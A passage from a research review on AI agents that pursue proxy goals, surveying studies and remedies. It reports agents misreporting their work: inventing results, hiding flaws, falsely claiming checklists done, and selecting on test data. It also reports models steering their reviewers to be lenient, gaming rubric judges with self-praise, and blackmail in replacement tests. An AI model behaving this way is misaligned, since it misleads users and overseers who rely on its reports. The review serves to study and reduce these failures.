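To score the results, a language model split the agent's conclusions and the published ones into single claims and compared them. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's claims that match a published one, and recall, *R*, is the share of published claims that the agent found. The final score is F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), multiplied by 100. Each system attempted each task three times. The table also shows how the researchers sorted the claims that didn't match.

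| System | F₁ | Contradicted the finding | Unrelated to the question | Too broad | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 65.5% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 41.9 | 70.9% | 14.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 37.9 | 66.7% | 28.3% | 0% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 31.9 | 42.0% | 47.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |

Wang, Bai and colleagues also traced errors to the stage where they began. Most came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer from writing or running code. Planning errors included "method deviation", where the agent used a different method from the original study, and "goal deviation", where it planned to answer a different question from the one it was given.

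The unrelated claims are the best indication of how often agents answered a different question. Combined with each system's precision, they suggest that very roughly 5% of Claude Code's claims did not address the question, compared with 30% for OpenHands with o4-mini. These figures could overstate goal deviation, because an agent may answer the question and then add something irrelevant. Three of the four systems were much more likely to address the question incorrectly than to stray from it. Replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 in OpenHands cut the unrelated share from 48% to 28%, which suggests that limited ability explains part of the problem.

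The agents did worst where the question called for a carefully controlled comparison. One published study tested whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups by removing every indication of race from patients' notes, adding back a single label and comparing the predictions. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues, the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of the four systems scored zero in all three attempts. Yet one agent's summary describes removing those clues and finding no significant difference between groups. Either the agent reported a step it hadn't taken, or it ran the right comparison and got a different result from the published one, and the F₁ score would be low in both cases.

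Most of these runs date from August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### Choosing the favourable result

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looks for signs that agents make their results look better than they are. It studies two open-source systems that produce whole machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It checks whether they choose easy benchmarks, let test data leak into training, report only favourable measures, or try many methods on the test data and then report the one that did best.

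A model may have memorised results on existing benchmarks, so the researchers invented a puzzle. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others.

For the first question, they offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. In some runs the list included the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. The share of The AI Scientist v2's choices that came from the easiest group was 18% without those scores and 47% with them. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets, but took the first four on the list in about 80% of its selections.

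When the previous score on a dataset is high, it is easy to do well but hard to set a record. The AI Scientist v2's choices therefore fit a proxy such as "get a high number" better than "beat earlier work", though it may have taken high scores as a sign of a sound benchmark. Agent Laboratory's choices look like a shortcut with no particular aim.

To test for leaks, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method without leaked test data could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 scored above that limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. It had used only part of the dataset or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

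On the third question, the researchers supplied two equally valid measures and arranged the data so that results would look worse on one of them. Neither system favoured the measure that made results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions.

The fourth test produced the clearest evidence of bias. Both systems run several experiments and then select one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues assembled sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The table gives the percentage of 200 trials in which each system selected each experiment.

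| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original results | Agent Laboratory, test results reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original results | The AI Scientist v2, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

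Test data are meant for one final check. Using them to choose among experiments is the same mistake as reporting the best of 20 analyses of the trial data. But the developers of both systems had given the selection step access to the test results, so the fault lies at least partly in the software around the model. This resembles reward misspecification, except that the faulty score is used while the system runs.

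Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing these faults. Luo and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the four faults in a set of projects, half of which contained them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing. It was right 74% of the time when also given the logs and code, but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the faults by hand, so natural ones may be easier or harder to detect.

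### Flaws that agents find and leave in

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined newer models and a wider range of science. They built 100 tasks from published research in seven fields and gave each one to eight combinations of model and software, for a total of 800 runs. Agents had to plan the study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review their own work. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and the other 30 had a numerical target.

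Experts studied complete runs and identified 45 failure patterns, which they classified by stage and by root cause. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 then inspected the code, data, logs and report from every run. The table shows some of the patterns.

| Pattern | Stage | Root cause | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw in its own work and leaves it | Review | Shallow or inflexible thinking | 82.5% |
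| Overclaims or hides negative results | Writing | Lack of scientific integrity | 78.1% |
| Draws a conclusion the method doesn't support | Analysis | Claims detached from evidence | 77.5% |
| Runs code that differs from the stated method | Execution | Claims detached from evidence | 72.1% |
| Validates a method circularly or by a shortcut | Execution | Lack of scientific integrity | 69.0% |
| Chooses a measure that doesn't fit the research objective | Planning | Lack of scientific integrity | 68.1% |
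| Stops searching the literature too soon | Retrieval | Shallow or inflexible thinking | 54.9% |
| Invents results | Analysis | Claims detached from evidence | 15.6% |
| Drifts away from the user's objective | Several | Lack of scientific integrity | 7.8% |

Lack of integrity accounted for 33.5% of all recorded failures, claims detached from evidence for 31.0%, and shallow or inflexible thinking for 27.6%. Engineering problems such as crashes and broken files made up only 7.9%.

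The percentages are probably too high. The judge's instructions normally required 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, at least three of them from the agent's final review, and a judge that found too few had to try again. Two of the six review patterns almost never occurred, so most of the required review issues had to fall under the other four. The instructions also specifically warned the judge about agents that name a flaw and don't act on it. The judge agreed well with human experts on 50 runs (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the experts used the same guidelines. The most common pattern is clearly real, but 82.5% is a poor estimate of its frequency.

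In one run, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything and did only slightly better than a constant forecast. The agent recognised this in its review and called its main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison, but it did neither, and its abstract still opened with the 22.4% improvement.

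An agent whose only goal was to look successful would have left that admission out of the report. The run looks more like the result of two separate habits, writing critical reviews and writing confident abstracts. Training on finished papers could plausibly teach both. Researchers usually fix a fatal flaw before they publish, so the weaknesses they disclose in published papers are mostly ones that don't invalidate the conclusions. A model trained on such papers could learn to confine criticism to one section and leave the abstract unchanged. That would be the same kind of goal misgeneralisation as Gopher's needless questions, although nobody has tested the idea on these agents.

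Fei and colleagues instead argue that current agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning that they don't check their work, act on what they find and question their approach. They attribute this to the models rather than the software around them, because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and software. But six of the eight used the same software, Claude Code, and no model was tested with more than one kind of software, so the comparison can't separate the models' effect from the software's. They also argue that agents already have the abilities needed to catch an unsupported claim, since the contradicting evidence is in their own files. If so, this isn't a capability failure. They didn't test whether requiring the agent to revise its report would solve the problem.

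Some of the other failures may come from underspecified requests. Each task described what earlier research had established and what remained unresolved, but withheld the published result. In one task, on how small firms adopt digital technology, the original paper measured prediction error, while the agent measured how adoption differed by firm size. The judge recorded this as a measure that didn't fit the objective, but a human researcher with the same brief might have made the same choice.

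An agent can also satisfy a clear target without doing the research. One task asked for a method that learns to solve equations from examples. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one equation, so the agent returned that formula and never opened the training data. The shortcut worked because the score measured only the accuracy of the predictions, and the formula's error was almost zero.

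Open-ended reports can mislead an automated scorer too. In a study of historical texts, an agent reported a cross-check based on a catalogue of 44 passages, but its code contained no such catalogue. The scorer gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code. A developer who trained a model with a scorer like that would be rewarding invented checks.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspects that this sort of training has already shaped the leading models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes Greenblatt's experience with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check. Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model acts to make its work appear successful, possibly at the expense of actual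 success.

When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published finding and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its summary. It tended to skip the parts that were harder to do and harder to check. The summary typically gave a long list of what the model had done, which implied that nothing was missing.

In another project, models built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed a tidy sample without mentioning the flaw, though it identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

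The model gave the right answer after a single question, so it was capable of spotting the fault. The models also usually admitted that a task was incomplete when Greenblatt asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent goal of appearing successful. But they were less candid with automated checks. Greenblatt's software required a model to state that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, and the model sometimes did so falsely.

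A second copy of the model can review the work, but Greenblatt found weaknesses in this arrangement. A model that launched its own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews more lenient. Its write-ups could also convince reviewers that it had achieved things it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings were a poor guide to real progress. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a model could do no better than guess when it had only the paper.

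In one case, Greenblatt had several runs compete to raise a score, then asked another model to describe and merge their methods. One run had raised its score by obvious cheating. The merging model didn't point this out until Greenblatt asked, and by then Greenblatt had wasted time building on the result.

Greenblatt's main hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded this behaviour. If a grader penalises a visible failure but overlooks a missing section, a model scores higher by skipping the difficult part without reporting it. That would be reward misspecification, like the undeserved credit that judges gave under rubrics. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain under perfect scoring. Whatever remained would be a better candidate for goal misgeneralisation.

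Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. Greenblatt suggests that in training, exceeding the limit may have ended the attempt in failure. If so, stopping early may be a habit that was correct in training. Newer software can condense the earlier work and let the model continue, so stopping early now only leaves the task incomplete.

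In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt attributes much of the behaviour to a mixture of motivations that happened to score well in training, a kind of kludge that the behavioural selection model allows for. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work.

This is one expert's account, without controlled comparisons, and Greenblatt acknowledges that many of the examples could reflect a lack of ability. The tasks were unusually long and difficult, and ordinary coding with frequent human input probably causes fewer problems. Other people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less, though it is also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

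Later evidence shows similar problems but suggests some improvement. In Fei and colleagues' study, overclaiming was among the ten most common failures for every model, including the newer Claude Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 had the fewest recorded failures overall and invented results in only 3 of its 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far in the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests. Yet according to the Redwood Research post, when Anthropic gave it impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time, much like earlier models.

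Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, and a 45% chance that they would be almost eliminated. Greenblatt was much less hopeful about tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. Deciding what three conflicting trials imply for people over 65 is one such task.

### Drift, or a goal that was wrong from the start

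An agent can also begin with the right objective and lose it during a long task, which is called goal drift. A misgeneralised goal comes from training, so it should affect the agent's first plan and reappear in a fresh run. Drift builds up within a single run, and restarting from the original request might fix it.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents one goal and then put them under pressure to pursue others. Every model drifted to some extent, but the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

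Drift was also uncommon in Fei and colleagues' research tasks, with clear cases in 62 of the 800 runs. They noted that most agents that missed the objective had done so from the start. In one run that did drift, an agent simulated how people and AI might share the work of processing archives, and got a usable result that contradicted its hypothesis. It then decided that its measure was flawed, built a second simulation, found it too slow and began to simplify it. Each step was reasonable, but the agent ran out of time before it had delivered anything.

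Two runs by Qwen3.7-Max ended for a different reason. In one, the agent planned the study, said it was ready for the next instruction and stopped. In the other, it started an experiment and asked what the user wanted it to focus on next. No user was present, so neither run produced a result. Like the LifeSearch agents' follow-up questions, these endings are better explained by a habit carried over from training than by drift, provided the agent knew it was working alone.

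Careful work doesn't guarantee a result either. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 timed its training code and found it very slow. The agent correctly attributed this to a one-off start-up delay and measured again. It then tested the code on real data and roughly halved its estimate of the speed. But it ended its turn while the training was still running, relying on a tool to wake it later. The session closed before that happened, and the agent never submitted a prediction. Its measurements were sound, so the missing prediction is poor evidence that it couldn't do the research.

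## What helps an assistant keep to the user's objective

The right remedy for a failure depends on its cause. The agent whose session closed before its training run had finished needed better software, and changing its training score would not have saved the result. If the user left out a fact, more varied training can't supply it. Nor will a fuller request fix a training score that rewards padding.

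| Cause | Remedy | Who can apply it | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training | Add cases where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour | Developer | Agents in small games |
| Faulty score | Vary or repair the rubric, regrade suspicious answers, stop training in time | Developer | Small open language models |
| Learned motive or habit | Train from a written specification of good behaviour | Developer | Tests of safety and sycophancy |
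| Underspecified request | Ask, state an assumption, or write a fuller request | Assistant and user | Some parts, on research reports |

### Cases that separate the two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin to the end, and larger shares helped more. The levels had always varied in layout and obstacles, but only random coin placement separated the coin from the end of the level.

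For the treatment review, the equivalent would be to add questions with thin and conflicting evidence, and to score reports on how well they explain the conflict. The 2% figure can't be relied on in general, though, since the agents in the cheese maze kept their proxy despite a good deal of variation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* helps explain why a few training cases that separate the user's objective from a similar one may not be enough. Standard training tries to maximise average reward, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Suppose 1% of an assistant's training questions have conflicting evidence. On those questions, a report that hides the conflict scores 0.3 and one that discloses it scores 0.8. On the rest, both kinds of report score the same. Always hiding conflicts then lowers the average score by only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so training that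 stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce an assistant that hides every conflict.

The paper's alternative is to train on the situations where the agent loses most. It measures the loss as regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward that anyone could have earned in the same situation:

regret(π, x) = max V(π′, x) − V(π, x)

Here V(π, x) is the average reward that an agent with policy π earns in situation x, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. During training, a second program keeps choosing situations where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better in them. In the example, the program would choose only questions with conflicting evidence. The regret on those questions is 0.5, so training couldn't get within 0.01 of its target until the assistant had stopped hiding conflicts.

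Choosing the questions with the lowest scores would work less well than choosing those with the highest regret, because some questions have no good answer. Even the best possible assistant might score only 0.2 on them. An assistant that reached that score would have zero regret, so a program that selects for regret would not choose those questions. The paper shows that training to improve the worst score instead of the worst regret can still produce a misgeneralised goal when some situations offer little reward to anyone.

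The paper proves that if an agent's largest regret is at most ε, its average shortfall is also at most ε on any mixture of the available situations. Standard training has no such guarantee when situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one are rare. In experiments on small grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than standard training, and the more advanced ones did better. Some of them still produced agents with the wrong goal, because a real program doesn't always find the situations with the highest regret.

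The proof also assumes that the developer can train on separating cases and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions are harder to meet for a literature review than for a maze. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for a review the way a program can calculate the shortest route to the cheese. A developer could estimate regret by comparing the score of the assistant's ordinary report with that of the best report it writes after detailed instructions. However, the judge's biases would affect the estimate. If the judge favours confident reports, the estimate would show no regret for a report that hides a conflict.

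No one can list every relevant variation in advance. Requests for reviews differ in field, length, the user's expertise, the age of the literature and much else. Twenty such features with only two values each give 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Worse, developers don't know which features the model has come to depend on. For example, before 2020, hardly anyone training an assistant to organise Alice's social life would have thought to vary whether there was a pandemic.

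Regret-based training eases this difficulty, because the program that chooses situations can work without a description of the proxy. But it can search only the situations the developer has made available, so it won't find a pandemic if none of them includes one. New training cases can also create new ambiguities, as may have happened with the models that aren't swayed by a user's "right?" but are still swayed by other leading questions.

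### Rubrics that are harder to exploit

A rubric is easier to exploit if it never changes. If every rubric has an item for clear organisation, a model that opens each answer with a bulleted summary earns those points on every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such tricks less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. The reward is the usual weighted score on the remaining criteria, and at least three always remain. Training compares several answers to the same question, all scored with the same shortened rubric.

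The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the models' answers to outside questions. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model size and subject | No criteria dropped | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
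|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are more convincing than those in medicine. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped. The repeat scored 23.1, so the apparent gain of 3 points disappeared.

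In science, the largest model improved most on the kinds of criteria that matter for a literature review. With half the criteria dropped, the share of comparison criteria it met rose from 42% to 56%, and the share of limitation criteria rose from 52% to 65%. It met almost none of the citation criteria, with or without dropout.

Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward a section on limitations and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole, which raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons.

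Dropout can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults before training begins. One language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion and still be bad. If the answer gets full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect, a third model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

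In their simplest example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. For the treatment review, the attacking model might describe all three trials accurately and then conclude that the benefit in younger adults will also occur in older ones. The repaired rubric would need a criterion that checks that inference.

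Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. Their rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better criteria.

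The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 general requests. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, often narrowly. They kept their lead when the tests controlled for length and formatting, which is indirect evidence that the lead didn't come from padding. The method relies on a language model to recognise defects, so any defect the model overlooks will stay out of the rubric.

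A developer can also check whether a judge has been giving credit for an answer's description of itself. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions. One model copied finished answers from a larger model that could see the rubric. The other wrote its own answers, with word-by-word guidance from the larger model, which could again see the rubric.

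After reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. One flagged answer claimed to contain a full derivation of at least 7,000 words and ended "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, while the other model's answer to the same question, which contained actual equations, scored 0.648.

The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it to ignore claims that an answer was correct or met the rubric. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could therefore recognise empty claims when told to. A phrase search will miss claims in unexpected wording, so for their final comparison the researchers required a judge to quote the passage that earned each point for content, and then checked the quotations.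 A developer could likewise require a judge to quote the passages that support a research assistant's claim to have critically appraised each trial, and then check them.

### When to stop training

In the science run without dropout, the largest model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5 and then fell by more than 20 points. If the researchers had stopped at the peak, the model would have scored about ten points higher than the dropout models did late in training. But the training judge's score was still rising, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much to run.

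Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which needs no judge. They call it the self-internalisation gap, and it measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it would write with the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the model sees the rubric and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

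gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

Each logarithm is an average per token, so long answers don't count for more. If the average log-probability is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

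In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the score from the reference panel of stronger judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The gap came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. In the two runs with the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, but nothing in the training judge's score indicated a problem.

The panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so the gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model's answers. A developer relying on the gap alone would have continued that run.

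Developers can also search the training records for signs that a model has begun to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent for this and tested it on the six runs in which their models had learned to collect a planted bonus. The agent had access to the questions, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed which feature the model was exploiting, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it had begun to spread.

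The best version found the exploitation in all six runs. Five of its estimates were within 16 steps of the reference date, and the sixth was 82 steps late. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs, probably because a blessing or self-praise looks harmless until it appears in every answer. All six runs contained exploitation of a single planted bias, so they can't show how often the agent would raise false alarms or how it would handle several biases at once. The agent doesn't repair the reward.

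Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that pure goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, doesn't show up in the training situations. These signals would therefore not reveal it.

### Shaping what the model learns to pursue

Training can also try to teach the intended goal directly, by giving the model a written specification of good behaviour and practice in applying it. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses a specification adapted partly from Claude's Constitution, with chapters on being safe, ethical and genuinely helpful. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, wrote its own training tasks from this specification.

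The tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact that changes the right response, such as whether someone has authorised an action. The model also writes a rubric for each task, then checks that a good response passes it, that bad ones fail, that the rubric and the good response both agree with the specification, and that the pair isn't too easy. This produced 7,137 pairs. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 responses to each task and learned from the best one that met the whole specification. The other version used reinforcement learning, and the reward was the rubric score multiplied by a score for following the specification.

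The tasks were single messages, but the effects carried over to longer work with tools. In tests where an email agent faced replacement, the base model took an unethical action such as blackmail 79.1% of the time. The first version of the training cut this to 3.8% and the second to 9.0%. When users challenged its answers to factual questions, the model ended on the correct answer 86.3% of the time after the first version, up from 84.2%. This result is the closest to a research assistant's work, and the improvement is small.

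When the specification covered only safety, the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8, whereas the full specification left it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to reason about the same specification on simpler, unpaired tasks, and unethical actions fell to 11.6%, so the specification seems to account for much of the benefit. The two sets of tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

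The pairs are attractive for research assistants because they include cases that separate a proxy from the intended goal. For example, a developer could pair two requests for a treatment review that differ only in whether the trials agree. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't test research tasks, and their model judged its own work. If a model rates confident reports as more helpful, this training could strengthen that tendency.

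Developers can also give a model written principles in its prompt, without further training. Meek and colleagues tested this on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. The principles worked well, but the researchers expect them to weaken over long tasks. The researchers also used labelled examples to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with cheating, and reduced activity along that direction whenever it passed a threshold. This cut cheating without much loss of ability, and it carried over to tasks in ordinary language. But the method requires examples of the bad behaviour, which a developer won't have for a proxy that nobody has noticed.

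Another approach is to assume that some training scores will always be faulty and try to make the consequences less harmful. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders suggests giving the model a harmless wish to score well on the current task before reinforcement learning begins. If a faulty score then rewarded cheating, training would strengthen that wish instead of a more dangerous one, such as a wish for power. When the model is in use, the developer would tell it that it already has the highest possible score. Cheating would gain it nothing, so its other motives, which the developer hopes are good, would determine what it does.

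The post reports no experimental results, and Anders lists several ways the plan could fail. The plan might make cheating more common by drawing attention to scores. The model might also come to associate its skills with scoring well and then work less hard once it believed its score was safe. The plan also wouldn't help with cheating that is only a reflex, since a model that pads reports out of habit would presumably keep doing so whatever it was told about its score.

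### Asking, or stating an assumption

None of these methods tells the assistant what a particular user wants. When a request leaves out something important, the assistant can ask, or it can make a reasonable assumption, state it and continue. A question is worth asking when the time it is likely to save exceeds the time it costs:

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* is the time lost if it is wrong, *q* is the chance that the user will reply with a usable answer, and *c* is the time taken by asking. The table applies this rule to the treatment review, using invented figures and setting *c* to five minutes per question.

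| What the request leaves out | *p* | *L* (minutes) | *q* | Expected saving (minutes) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes matter most | 0.4 | 120 | 0.9 | 43 | Ask |
| Whether to list trials by date or by size | 0.4 | 5 | 0.9 | 2 | Assume and continue |
| Which outcomes matter most, with no user present | 0.4 | 120 | 0 | 0 | State the assumption and continue |

The last row applies to the agents that ended an automated test with a follow-up question. They could have put their assumption in the first line of the report, where a user would see it before relying on anything else. Stating the assumption clearly also reduces *L*, because the user discovers a wrong guess in seconds. If two readings of the request need nearly the same research, the assistant can cover both.

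The rule is simple arithmetic, not an experimental finding, and an assistant may estimate *p* badly. A model that has learned a proxy may not detect that anything is missing. The minimax regret paper cites related work on reinforcement learning agents by Trinh and colleagues (2024), who studied how an agent can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

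To train an assistant to ask questions only when a request is incomplete, a developer could pair a request that names the important outcomes with one that doesn't, and reward a question only on the second. An assistant that always asks, as Gopher did, would lose points, and so would one that never asks.

### The treatment review, rewritten

The researcher doesn't need to wait for better training. Suppose the original request was "Does this treatment work in people over 65? I suspect it does, and I'm deciding whether to run a trial." A fuller version might read:

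> I'm deciding whether to run a new trial of this treatment in people over 65. The outcome that matters most is falls, followed by serious side effects. A reduction in falls of less than 10% wouldn't be worthwhile. Review only randomised trials that report results for that age group, even if other studies are larger or newer. I'll drop my trial if the existing ones clearly show a worthwhile benefit or clearly rule one out, and go ahead if they leave the question open. Put any conflict between trials in the opening summary, and don't make a conclusion stronger or broader than its evidence. For each trial, give the number of participants over 65 and the passage that supports each result. List any paper you couldn't open and any result you looked for but didn't find. Don't fill those gaps with findings from younger adults. If my answer to a question would change which trials you include, ask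 before you start. If I don't reply, state your assumption in the first line and continue.

The new version leaves out the researcher's hunch and includes what would lead to each decision, so that an assistant inclined to please can't easily tell which result the researcher hopes for. Nobody has tested the request as a whole, and some parts have better evidence than others.

| Part of the request | Basis for including it |
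|---|---|
| Conclusions no stronger than the evidence | Direct test: with full documents, similar instructions roughly halved the share of misleading conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' study |
| No mention of the hunch | Related test: all 18 models in Botas and colleagues' study moved further towards users' apparent beliefs on tasks than on questions |
| Specific exclusions and reporting rules | Related tests: Kaliutau's checklist of specific changes helped judges, while Peters and Chin-Yee's general request to avoid inaccuracies made summaries broader |
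| The outcome that matters | One example: an agent in Fei and colleagues' study had no stated measure and chose a different one from the original paper's |
| The decision and what would settle it | Reasoning about what the researcher needs |
| A list of missing evidence | Reasoning: a gap that the report mentions is easier to check than one it has filled |
| When to ask and when to assume | The arithmetic above |

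Instructions rarely remove a habit completely. Even models asked to preserve an author's voice still changed it. If the report still obscures a conflict after a request like this one, the researcher learns that missing information is a less likely explanation for the assistant's behaviour.

The researcher should also attach the full papers if possible, because the instructions work better with them. They should look up each reference in a database instead of relying on agreement between models. A second model can help check the work if it has the search records and the papers as well as the finished report.
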